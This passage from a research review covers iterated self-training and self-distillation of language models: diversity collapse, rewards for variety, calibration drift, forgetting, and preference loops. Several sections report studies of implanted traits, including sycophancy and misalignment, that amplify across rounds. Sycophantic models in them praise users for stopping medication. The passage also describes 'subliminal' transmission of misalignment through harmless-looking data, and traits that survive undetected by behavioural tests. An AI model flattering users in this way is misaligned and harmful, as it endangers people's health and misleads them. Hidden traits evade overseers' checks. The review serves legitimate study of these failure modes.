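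The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 16,000 graphs with three random seeds for each method. The self-distilled student did well on its first attempt and was the best method on larger graphs, where every route had 20 nodes, but additional attempts hardly helped. It also used the fewest categories, and it failed completely on a harder test in which missing links blocked the routes to one of the two targets. GRPO, which rewards correct paths without showing the teacher an example, produced more varied outputs, and adding a reward for using different categories increased their variety considerably.

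They then trained two larger models on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The table shows scores averaged over the four subjects and three seeds.

| Model and training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

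Self-distillation did better on the first attempt but worse over sixteen attempts, with some exceptions. In materials science, for instance, the self-distilled Olmo model was ahead on both measures.

Multiple-choice questions are a weak test of diversity, because a model that guesses at random among four options has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 attempts. GRPO's higher pass@16 could therefore reflect uncertainty about the answer as well as a wider range of reasoning. The graph task is better evidence because it counts strategies directly. Average token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is at each word, would have been a misleading measure of diversity on the science questions, because it was higher for self-distillation even though extra attempts helped that model less.

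Training a student to match a teacher that has seen the solution can also reduce useful hesitation. Robert and Qader describe studies in which such a teacher gives less probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student then explores fewer alternatives, although it still has to find the solution without seeing it first.

### Samplers that sharpen the distribution

A loop can narrow even if the objective has no such bias. Sampling below temperature 1 makes common tokens more common, and a student trained on those samples learns this shift. If each response in the four-response example were a single token, five rounds of sampling at temperature 0.7 and training on the samples, without selection, would raise A from 40% to 84%. In Srivastava's experiment, every diversity measure fell when GPT-2 trained on samples drawn at 0.7 and rose when the samples were drawn at 1.25.

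*Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Han, 2026) examines masked diffusion models, for which this problem is hard to avoid. These models start with blank positions and fill in several at once. They choose those tokens independently, so they can lose the connections between them. If the next two words should be either "New York" or "Los Angeles", filling both positions in one step can produce "New Angeles". Even a student that learned perfectly from these samples would learn their distortions.

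LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B answered 2,000 grade-school mathematics questions in each of four rounds and trained on their own answers. Under the usual sampling rule, the model proposes a token for every blank position and keeps the most probable ones. Han proved that when positions are independent, this rule never lowers the probability of the most likely token. The table shows accuracy and Self-BLEU, a measure of how much wording the answers share.

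| Loop | Self-BLEU, start and end | Accuracy, start and end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, all answers | 0.62, 0.73 | 61.2, 50.1 |
| LLaDA, correct answers only | 0.62, 0.80 | 61.2, 65.2 |
| Dream, all answers | 0.43, 0.62 | 41.5, 30.3 |

Keeping only correct answers prevented the loss of accuracy but made the answers even more alike. That result comes from a single run, and a second run of the first loop ended at 39.5% accuracy, so the exact figures are uncertain.

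Filling positions in random order caused a different failure. In LLaDA, the marker that ends an answer moved earlier, from around token 199 to token 47, while text continued after it. To separate the causes, Han had the student from the first round write one token at a time. In that student, training error had moved the marker by about 52 tokens, and parallel sampling moved it by another 48. Filtering for correct answers raised LLaDA's measured accuracy from 13.5% to 21.7%, but the filter also accepted numbers that came after the marker. Accuracy on the text before the marker fell from 12.9% to 1.6%.

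### Rewarding variety

The most direct remedy is to include diversity in the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called Darling, which generates eight responses to a prompt and uses a classifier to decide which mean the same thing. It multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. If seven responses are equivalent and the eighth is different, the eighth gets a factor of 1 and the others get 1/7. An answer's reward therefore falls as it becomes more common, but a strange, poor answer still gets little reward because its quality score is low.

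Li and colleagues compared Darling with ordinary GRPO and with DivPO, a version of DPO that chooses the most unusual good response as the preferred one. The table shows the average number of distinct answers per prompt on a test of novelty and the length-corrected win rate with GPT-4o as judge.

| Model and training | Distinct answers | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 5.28 | 31.9 |
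| Llama 8B, GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7 |
| Llama 8B, DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5 |
| Llama 8B, Darling | 5.49 | 55.2 |
| Llama 70B, before training | 2.95 | 44.6 |
| Llama 70B, GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3 |
| Llama 70B, Darling | 4.26 | 80.4 |

Reward training without the diversity term removed about three fifths of the smaller model's distinct answers. With the term, both models' answers became better and more varied, so the usual trade-off between quality and diversity was not inevitable here. Li and colleagues think diversity improves quality by making the model explore more during training. They didn't repeat the process from a new anchor, so it is unknown whether the advantage would last over many rounds.

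Darling's reward changes the training target. It pushes the model to give two equally good answers equally often, whatever their original ratio. This is useful for brainstorming but doesn't reproduce how often people would give each answer.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lets the user decide when to ask for variety. It trains one model to answer under several numbered roles and rewards each response for differing from the other roles' responses. A response can earn this bonus only if its quality exceeds a threshold set from the original model's answers to the same prompt. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. Its average score on seven general tests also rose by 10.3 percentage points. Without a role number, the model gives a single ordinary answer, which is better for questions such as a person's date of birth.

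Distillation can preserve variety without a separate diversity reward. In *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026), standard on-policy distillation raised a student's pass@1 on one programming test from 64.6% to 69.5% but lowered its pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, from 73.5% to 72.9%. A modified method reached 71.6% on pass@1 and 73.8% on pass@16. On competition mathematics, the modified method's lead over the standard one grew from about 2 points with one attempt to 4 or 5 points with 8 to 16 attempts.

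For self-distillation, Robert and Qader recommend showing the teacher diverse correct answers. Nicolicioiu and colleagues had already tried this on the graph task, using external demonstrations at several levels of diversity, but every student ended up with low diversity. Averaging the feedback of three teachers that had seen different answers didn't help on the science questions either, where pass@16 for Qwen3-8B was 78.5%, against 78.7% with one teacher.

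### Varying the questions and the models

The prompts in a loop can also lose variety. *R-Diverse* (2026) studied self-play, in which a model learns from questions it generates. With an earlier method, R-Zero, a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score reached 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by round five. R-Diverse penalises questions that repeat earlier ones or test the same skill in different words. With this method, the score rose every round and reached 52.6. This is some of the clearest evidence that preserving diversity can keep a loop improving for more rounds, although the diversity here is in the questions, not the answers.

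Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, varied the number of models instead. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. In each of ten rounds, the models generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them again. The researchers measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

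A single model did best over the first two or three rounds because it had the most training data. Over all ten rounds, four models had the best average, and in a 20-round test the best number of models kept rising. With larger models of 350 million parameters, sixteen did best over ten rounds. Hodel and West suggest that each model gains information from the others and degrades less because it trains on less synthetic text. Their loop did not select outputs by preference, so a shared reward model might still push all the students toward the same answers.

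### When narrowing is harmless

Narrowing does little harm to the user when one answer is enough and the model has settled on a good one. This is close to what happened on the programming test where nearly all the lost diversity came from errors. With stories, it is harder to judge whether narrowing harms the user. Both fully trained versions of Olmo 3 beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The training therefore helps someone who wants one good story, but may not help someone who wants sixteen ideas.

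Converging on a wrong answer is worse than giving varied answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on a test of common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer. The models had often converged on the misconception.

The developer may also need variety that the user does not, because selection works only on samples that differ. A developer can keep the training samples varied and still give users the model's most likely answer.

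A narrow default is easier to accept if users can ask for something else. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether they still can by training models toward one side of cultural disagreements, such as individual choice against group loyalty. The favoured side came to dominate the models' ordinary answers. With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when prompted to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched that side. Training them only to recognise the two positions restored much of their ability to take the other side and left their default answers mostly unchanged.

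## Do traits that nobody selected for drift as well?

A student that trains on its predecessor's text picks up the predecessor's tone, opinions and level of certainty, even though selection is meant to change only the behaviour that people have preferences about. If a model is slightly sycophantic (it tells users what they want to hear), the next round's training data will be slightly sycophantic too, even when the reward has nothing to do with sycophancy. The habit could then grow, stay the same or fade.

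One theoretical reason to expect growth is that repeated self-training strengthens a model's prior biases, provided that the model learns from examples roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Ren and colleagues proved this in 2024, according to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026). A toy calculation illustrates the effect on a trait added from outside. Suppose a model's own inclinations count for as much as ten examples, and every round starts from those inclinations and learns from n samples of the previous model's output. On average, the gap between how often the trait appears and how often the model is inclined to show it shrinks each round to n/(n + 10) of its previous size. After six rounds, 18% of the gap remains if n = 30, and 94% if n = 1,000. An added trait should therefore fade quickly with little data per round and slowly with a lot, while habits already in the starting weights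 return.

### Seven implanted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* ("idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further). They implanted one of seven traits in a model: sycophancy, misalignment (reckless advice), misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious faith in luck, a mystical style they call bliss, or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They then trained each later model on its predecessor's output. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100, on 12 prompts per trait. They counted a run as amplification if the score in any round from the fourth on was at least 15 points above that of the first implanted model.

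The experiments used three kinds of training: fine-tuning on answers to users' questions, fine-tuning on free-form documents, and DPO. In the main fine-tuning experiments, every round restarted from the original weights, so the trait could pass from one round to the next only through the text.

Traits mostly persisted or decayed under fine-tuning. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score stayed roughly level, and in one set of runs it lasted for 20 rounds without growing. The exceptions came from small datasets. Faith in luck grew when Roe and colleagues implanted it with 24 examples and then drew 30 or 40 answers per round. When they implanted it with 26 examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Of 270 runs on documents, 12 amplified a trait. In the clearest case, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50.

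This amplification looks more like luck than a steady force. Roe and colleagues reran several set-ups that had amplified a trait, using new random seeds. When they kept the same implanted model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait again, and in 36 of those the trait was hopelessness. When they also retrained the implanted model, only 1 of 170 did. The second figure probably overstates how fragile the effect is, because many of the retrained models never picked up the trait and so had nothing to amplify.

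Amplification usually made the model incoherent as well. The luckiest model answered in strings of emojis, and hopeless ones repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues see this incoherence as a natural brake, since nobody would deploy such a model. The brake is weakest for sycophancy, one of the traits that developers have most reason to worry about. The sycophantic models were repetitive but still fluent when they praised users for stopping their medication or skipping surgery.

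### Always preferring the newer model

The result was different with DPO, where each round used the latest model's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and continued training from the latest weights. Faith in luck and bliss rose strongly over a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose. The judge still rated most of the amplified models as coherent, although their sentences became much shorter.

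Restarting each round from the original weights mostly stopped the trait from growing. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even there the score stopped rising after the second round. Continual training on documents amplified nothing, so carrying the weights forward wasn't enough by itself to cause growth. The trait grew reliably only when the comparisons favored it and each round started from the previous round's weights.

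The DPO loss alone doesn't explain why resetting works. The labels here depend only on which model wrote a response, as in PBSD, so the same formula gives the optimum. Leaving out normalising constants, it is

continual: log(next/original) = (1 + 1/beta) × log(latest/original)

reset: log(next/original) = (1/beta) × log(latest/original)

With beta = 0.1, one round of training to the optimum would multiply the latest model's difference from the original by 11 in the continual loop and by 10 with resets. The actual rounds stopped far short of the optimum, since most used 160 pairs or fewer and showed each pair to the model once. Continual training therefore accumulates many small steps, while a reset loop repeats the first small step. If this explanation is right, resetting will protect less when each round trains for longer, which would also explain the exception.

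Early measurements would have given little warning, because trait scores in the first rounds were close to the original model's. But the pairs already contained enough of a difference for later rounds to amplify. Amplification also occurred when the rejected responses came from the model two versions back instead of the original.

Always preferring the newer model does select for the trait, though nobody has named it, because the trait is the main difference between the newer model and the original. Real users would be less consistent, but Roe and colleagues argue that they may still reward agreeableness or warmth often enough to push the model in one direction. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* uses a weaker version of this rule when it takes rejected responses from the initial model.

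The DPO experiments used only a 4-billion-parameter model, whereas the fine-tuning runs went up to 70 billion. The scores are noisy because they come from only twelve prompts and a small model as judge. The biggest limitation is that all seven traits were implanted just before the loop began, using a few dozen to a few hundred examples. According to the Bayesian argument, a loop will strengthen habits from pretraining, which are part of the starting weights, even when it lets an implanted trait fade.

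### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Deleting every response that shows a trait can fail to keep the trait from passing to a student model, as *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed. A teacher model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment passed through harmless-looking data in the same way. A peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in Nature in 2026. The traits were simple, such as a favourite animal or tree, and Nature Asia reports the researchers' caution that more complex traits need further study.

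Their theoretical explanation relies on the teacher and student sharing the same starting weights, and a simplified version is short. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change v. Its outputs on any set of prompts then differ by about Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that takes a gradient step to reduce its squared error against the teacher's outputs moves in the direction JᵀJv. The overlap of that step with v is

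vᵀJᵀJv = ‖Jv‖²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any prompts, including requests for numbers, therefore moves the student toward the teacher's change or leaves it where it is. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it can occur when they don't, but is then much weaker. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

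| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The first three rows come from Pythia models with 160 million parameters. The student also acquired the preference when it wrote the text itself and the teacher supplied only next-token probabilities, as in on-policy distillation.

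Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to each weight matrix instead of the matrix itself. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the prompt it had trained with, but in only 13% without a prompt. The rate before training was 9%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, but their model was much smaller.

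*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that training installs a direction in the student's internal activations that closely matches the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can reappear in the student as a different, related trait, sometimes more strongly than the original, so testing only for the original can miss it.

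In preference distillation, the student usually starts as a copy of the anchor, which is when transfer is strongest. But strong transfer in one round doesn't imply that a trait will grow over many. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the owl experiment for ten generations, each a fresh copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on its predecessor's numbers. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation, then by about a tenth of its remaining value each generation, reaching 21.1% in the tenth. Vo and colleagues chose the original teachers for two of the three chains because they wrote usable number sequences unusually often, so other teachers might give different rates.

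Without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every prompt. Adding one student's shift to the untrained model's activations made that model mention owls, even with no system prompt. The trait had therefore survived, although a behavioural test alone would have missed it.

### Growing confidence without growing knowledge

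Confidence can drift even when the original model has no unusual trait to pass on. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for five rounds on its own answers, right or wrong, to 3,000 trivia questions. They tested it on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

Before training, the model was far too confident, with an average confidence of 96% but an accuracy of 57%. Sumit and colleagues therefore rescaled its logits until confidence matched accuracy, then applied the same rescaling to the later models. After five rounds, accuracy had barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 points. Accuracy also fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the 20% of questions where the model was most confident.

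Self-training doesn't have to cause this. The average of ∇ log student over the student's own samples is zero, which is also why log Z dropped out of the reverse-KL gradient, so training on exact samples doesn't push the model in any direction on average. The standard loop didn't train this way. It trained on each answer twice, which pulls the model toward that one answer instead of toward its whole distribution. It also used top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, here roughly the last 5% of the probability.

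Sumit and colleagues measured the model's average entropy per token on its own answers. In the standard loop, each round kept 80% of the previous round's entropy. Turning off top-p raised this to 86%, and training once on each answer raised it to 94%. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 in the last, though they ran this version only once.

The table compares remedies after five rounds. The last column gives the chance that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance was 0.711 at the start.

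| Change to the loop | Entropy kept per round | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | +4.9 | 0.704 |
| Train once on each answer | 94% | −1.7 | 0.727 |
| Ignore tokens predicted with over 90% confidence | 83% | −1.9 | 0.714 |
| Reward entropy | 86% | 0.0 | 0.715 |
| Give confident tokens less weight (focal loss) | 97% | −13.2 | 0.742 |
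| Train on two exact samples per question | 90% | −6.9 | 0.742 |
| Replace half the answers with reference answers | 131% | −19.0 | 0.720 |

No single remedy both kept average confidence right and clearly improved the ranking. Mixing in reference data, the usual defence against model collapse, left the model badly underconfident. But most of these errors are easy to correct afterwards. Sumit and colleagues rescaled each model's logits until its average entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated starting model. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers. For the focal loss, it cut the calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) from 14.7 to 9.4 points. Rescaling with the correct answers would have cut it to 9.1.

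Selecting answers by the model's own confidence widened the gap between confidence and accuracy. When the loop kept only the more confident half of the answers, confidence ended 4.6 points above accuracy, compared with 0.3 points below it when the loop kept a random half. This result comes from a single run, but it agrees with the sharpening that theory predicts when a model's own log-probability serves as the reward. None of these loops had an outside reward, so they don't show whether a good reward signal would correct the drift or add to it.

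### Losing the habit of doubt

On-policy self-distillation can make a model sound more certain within a single training run, because the student learns to imitate a teacher that is given the solution and therefore expresses less uncertainty.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 mathematics problems, with and without the full solution in its prompt. The model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 183 times per response without the solution and 9 times with it. Its responses were also a seventh as long when it had the solution.

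They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. Training on responses written without the solution lowered its AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on responses written with the solution lowered it to 20.2%. A filter for correct answers would have accepted both sets. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), by many of the same researchers, reports similar losses in two other models, from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%. The test has 30 problems, so those are losses of two and four correct answers.

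In these comparisons, the responses differ in length as well as in how much doubt they express. To test the effect of doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on ten hedging words. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though less than under self-distillation. So suppressing these words causes some of the drop in scores, presumably because they often introduce a check or a change of approach.

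The effect depends on how varied the problems are. Self-distillation did well in chemistry, where the training and test questions came from the same six types. On small sets of mathematics problems, it also raised training scores quickly and shortened responses by up to a factor of eight. But scores on unfamiliar problems fell, especially with the smallest training sets.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that self-distillation lowered average accuracy on three mathematics competitions in all five models trained to reason at length before answering. The largest drop was from 37.2% to 30.8%, and the smallest was from 61.2% to 60.4%. The distilled models often did as well as before, or better, when limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but they did worse when they could use 32,000 or more.

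Training had cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, so the students might have lost the ability to reason for longer. Kaur and colleagues tested this with a larger teacher and the same cutoff. The smallest student's score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher was given only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher was also given the solution, so the short cutoff can't be the whole cause. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it a full solution.

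The trained students also checked and hedged less. Verification words fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, while backtracking and hedging words fell by only 2% and 4%. Changes this small seem unlikely to explain the loss of accuracy on their own. Kaur and colleagues suspect a broader effect, in which the informed teacher discourages the student at points where several lines of reasoning are still open, but they don't claim to have proved that this is the cause.

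In Yu and colleagues' experiments with PBSD, the earlier form of self-distillation raised the average competition score of their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whereas Kaur and colleagues saw a fall from 63.5% to 57.8% for a model of the same family and size. They note that recent versions of the method switch off the teacher's signal on words of deliberation to keep training stable, so whether self-distillation helps or harms may depend on details of the training method.

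Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, describe another unwanted habit, in which students sometimes justify a step by citing a reference solution that they don't have. They adjusted the teacher's internal activations to discourage such references and encourage reconsideration. This returned both behaviours to the original model's levels and improved accuracy over ordinary self-distillation.

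These single runs are closer to a repeated loop when the teacher is also updated during training. Kim and colleagues found that moving the teacher 5% of the way toward the student at each update shortened responses and lowered scores more than keeping the teacher fixed. As the student becomes more confident, the updates make the teacher more confident too, and that teacher then trains the student further.

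Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, also got poor results from a teacher that moved 5% at every step. After mathematics training, the student averaged 65.3% on five tests, compared with 71.9% with a fixed teacher. Copying the student into the teacher every ten steps, and leaving the teacher unchanged in between, gave 72.9%, so updating the teacher was not harmful in itself, at least over one training run.

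### Forgetting earlier skills

Wang and colleagues also trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. The results show how side effects build up from one stage to the next, but not what would happen if one task were repeated.

The model learned the first two subjects faster with self-distillation than with GRPO. With a fixed teacher, self-distillation raised the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, that score had fallen to 34.4%, and accuracy on tool use was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the untrained model. With a continuously updated teacher, the model collapsed after the third subject. The model trained with GRPO finished above the untrained model in every category.

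Forgetting was worst on tasks moderately similar to the training task. Training only on mathematics with self-distillation lowered accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 62.9% to 58.7%, while training with GRPO left it almost unchanged at 62.8%. Accuracy mostly improved on tasks that were either very similar to the training task or very different from it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a moderately similar task is close enough for the training to disturb it but too different to benefit.

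Their theory of the difference starts from the smallest change, measured by KL divergence from the original model, that achieves a given success rate. If each response either succeeds or fails, this change multiplies the probabilities of all successful responses by the same factor. A teacher that has seen one solution tends to favour responses resembling it, which moves the student farther from the original for the same accuracy.

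Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. Raising them to 0.4 and 0.2 makes the model right 60% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.19 nats from the original. Putting all 60% on the first answer gives the same accuracy at 0.44 nats. Earlier work has linked larger KL divergence to more forgetting, so Wang and colleagues expect the extra divergence to make the model lose other skills. A student that learned an exponential tilt perfectly would not add this divergence, because the tilt keeps equally rewarded answers in their original ratio.

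Undoing part of the weight change recovers some of what the model forgot. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on mathematics and kept only the 16 strongest components of the change to each weight matrix, at half strength. Accuracy on logic puzzles had fallen from 81.6% to 74.5% after the training and recovered to 79.4%, but the score on AIME problems fell from 56.4% to 50.2%.

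## Whose preferences survive many rounds?

With a single fixed reward, a perfect loop ends up producing the responses that the reward ranks highest. But the people who shape a real loop often disagree. A developer may want short answers because they cost less to generate, while many users want thorough ones. People's tastes can also change as they use a model, and some people may vote dishonestly. Whose preferences survive depends on how the loop combines conflicting choices as well as on how many people hold each view.

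### A developer and the public choose in turn

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models a loop with two selectors. In each round, the developer draws a pool of outputs and picks from it by Luce's rule, using its own reward. A new model trains on those picks. The public then picks from a pool of the new model's outputs using a different reward, much as people share or upvote outputs they like, and these picks join the data for later rounds.

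They state three theorems about where this loop ends:

- If both sides have the same favourites, only those favourites survive.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives.
- If their favourites don't overlap at all, only the developer's survive, and the public decides which of those remain.

We can test these results on a small example. Suppose an answer can be short, medium or long, and the public and the developer each give it a weight of exp(reward). If the pools are large and the public's picks supply the developer's next pool, each round multiplies an answer's probability by both weights and renormalises. The table shows each answer's share after four rounds if all three start at one third.

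| Favourites | Developer's weights | Public's weights | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Partly overlapping | 3, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 3 | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| In conflict | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 19% | 61% | 19% |

The case of conflict contradicts the theorem. By the theorem, the short answer should take over because it is the developer's only favourite. But the combined weights are 3, 4 and 3, so the medium answer eventually wins, even though it is nobody's favourite. Going first gives the developer no advantage, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. With pools of two, order matters slightly. The shares after four rounds are 25%, 53% and 22%, and the medium answer still wins in the end.

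The discrepancy seems to come from the paper's simplifying assumption that each new model equals the developer's selection from the previous one. Taken literally, this gives the public no influence on the model, and long answers fall to 1% after four rounds. If the public's picks do feed back into the model, the answer with the highest total reward wins. Neither version generally ends with the developer's favourites refined by the public.

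The strength of each side's selection matters more than the order. If the developer doubles its rewards, its weights become 9, 4 and 1, the combined weights become 9, 8 and 3, and the short answer wins. A side can therefore gain by exaggerating its preferences in this loop, although under another of the paper's theorems neither side can gain by misreporting them.

Falahati and colleagues also ran two simulations, which don't settle the question. In one, outputs are points on a plane, and the developer and the public each prefer points inside their own circle. When the circles didn't overlap, the points gathered in the part of the developer's circle that the public liked best. But if both sides choose equally sharply, the point in the developer's circle nearest the public's circle also ties for the highest total reward, so the result fits both accounts.

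In the other simulation, GPT-2 learned to write sentences of a preferred length. When the developer's and the public's preferences conflicted, it settled at around four words, while the public wanted five or six. The paper gives the developer's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. Four words could therefore be the length in the developer's range closest to the public's, or a compromise outside both ranges.

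### Three properties that conflict

The paper's main result is an impossibility theorem. It says that when the two sides' favourites differ, no loop of this kind can have all three of these properties:

- Coverage: answers that only one side ranks highest keep some share of the output indefinitely, for both sides.
- Equal influence: swapping the two sides' rewards leaves the outcome unchanged.
- Independence from the start: the initial model's probabilities don't affect the outcome.

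The conflict example fits this theorem. The medium answer wins from any nonzero starting shares, even if the two sides swap preferences, but coverage fails. If we remove the medium answer, the short and long answers have equal combined weights, so both survive and keep their starting ratio forever.

This trade-off holds generally when pools are large. Two answers can both survive only if their combined weights tie, as they do here, so coverage conflicts with independence from the starting point even if equal influence is not a goal.

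Falahati and colleagues claim the result for every repeated loop based on Bradley-Terry choices, which is too broad. A loop can have all three properties if the two sides choose at the same time instead of in turn, each supplying half the training data. With large pools and only short and long answers, this loop settles at half of each from any start that includes both. When long answers become rare, the side that prefers them concentrates its picks on the few that appear, which raises their share again.

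The theorem also assumes fixed rewards, perfect training and endless repetition. Real loops often stop after three or four rounds, when the output may still be far from the limit. In the conflict example, each side's favourite still makes up 19% of the output after four rounds and takes 16 rounds to fall below 1%. But when the favourites partly overlap, the answers that only one side ranks highest fall to about 1% after four rounds. The theorem doesn't give this speed, which depends on the gap between combined weights.

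### How a minority's favourite shrinks

Suppose now that 70% of users prefer short answers, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and 30% prefer long ones, with weights of 1, 2 and 3. Each choice comes from one person, who judges the whole pool. With large pools, the shares change as follows.

| Round | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| 2 | 46% | 33% | 22% |
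| 3 | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| 4 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Limit | 82% | 15% | 2% |

After four rounds, long answers, the minority's favourite, make up a share of the outputs that is half the minority's share of users. The minority keeps picking them out of large pools, so they never quite disappear. With pools of two they do, because people can't choose an answer they aren't shown. In that case, once long answers are rare, their share falls by about a fifth every round. Wei and colleagues give a general formula for several groups choosing side by side, but leave its long-run behaviour open.

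Averaging everyone's tastes before selecting hurts minorities more. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, taste varies separately for each candidate in a pool, so when pools are large, only an answer's average weight matters. In the example, the averages are 2.4, 2.0 and 1.6, and the paper's theorem implies that short answers take over completely. A single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons would probably have a similar effect.

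Under this rule, the favourite of even a 51% majority would eventually displace all other outputs. But the average weights would be 2.02, 2.00 and 1.98, so the minority's favourite would take about 225 rounds to fall from 33% to 1%. The paper also proves that such limits are unstable, since a tiny change in rewards can change which output wins. With pools of two, it proves that the loop has a single stable end point if reference data make up more than half of each round's training data.

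### When tastes follow the model

To model changing preferences, Wei and colleagues describe each output by a list of features, such as its topic or style, and people's tastes by a matching list of weights. An output's reward is high when its features match those tastes. After each round, tastes move toward the model's average output:

new tastes = (1 − β) × old tastes + β × average features of the new model's output

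A two-response example shows how an early advantage can become permanent. Suppose the model gives response A 80% of the time and B 20%, but people slightly prefer B, with rewards of 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A. If tastes stayed fixed, repeated tilts would put B ahead after seven rounds. If tastes instead move 10% of the way toward the model's output each round, A's share falls to 73% after four rounds, but by then people prefer A, so its share rises from the fifth round on and B never catches up.

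Their theorems show that such lock-in can happen without reference data but not with enough of it. The experiments used simulated users. At first, about 10% of the images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10 were aeroplanes. When the users started out preferring aeroplanes, that share rose to more than 95% after 20 rounds without real images. When they started out preferring cats, cats came to dominate instead. GPT-2 was trained on news stories in four categories, and when users started out preferring sport, more than 90% of its stories were about sport by round ten. When real images made up 90% of each round's data, the image generator kept producing its ten classes in roughly equal shares under both starting preferences.

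These runs are weak evidence about changing tastes. Tastes moved only 1% of the way toward the output each round, so at least 82% of the original preference remained after 20 rounds, and fixed tastes would have given almost the same result. A run with a 30% drift rate is more informative. Tastes first spread out toward the balanced output, which weakened selection, then moved back toward aeroplanes as these became more common. None of the described runs tested whether a common output could overcome an initial preference for something else, as A does in the example.

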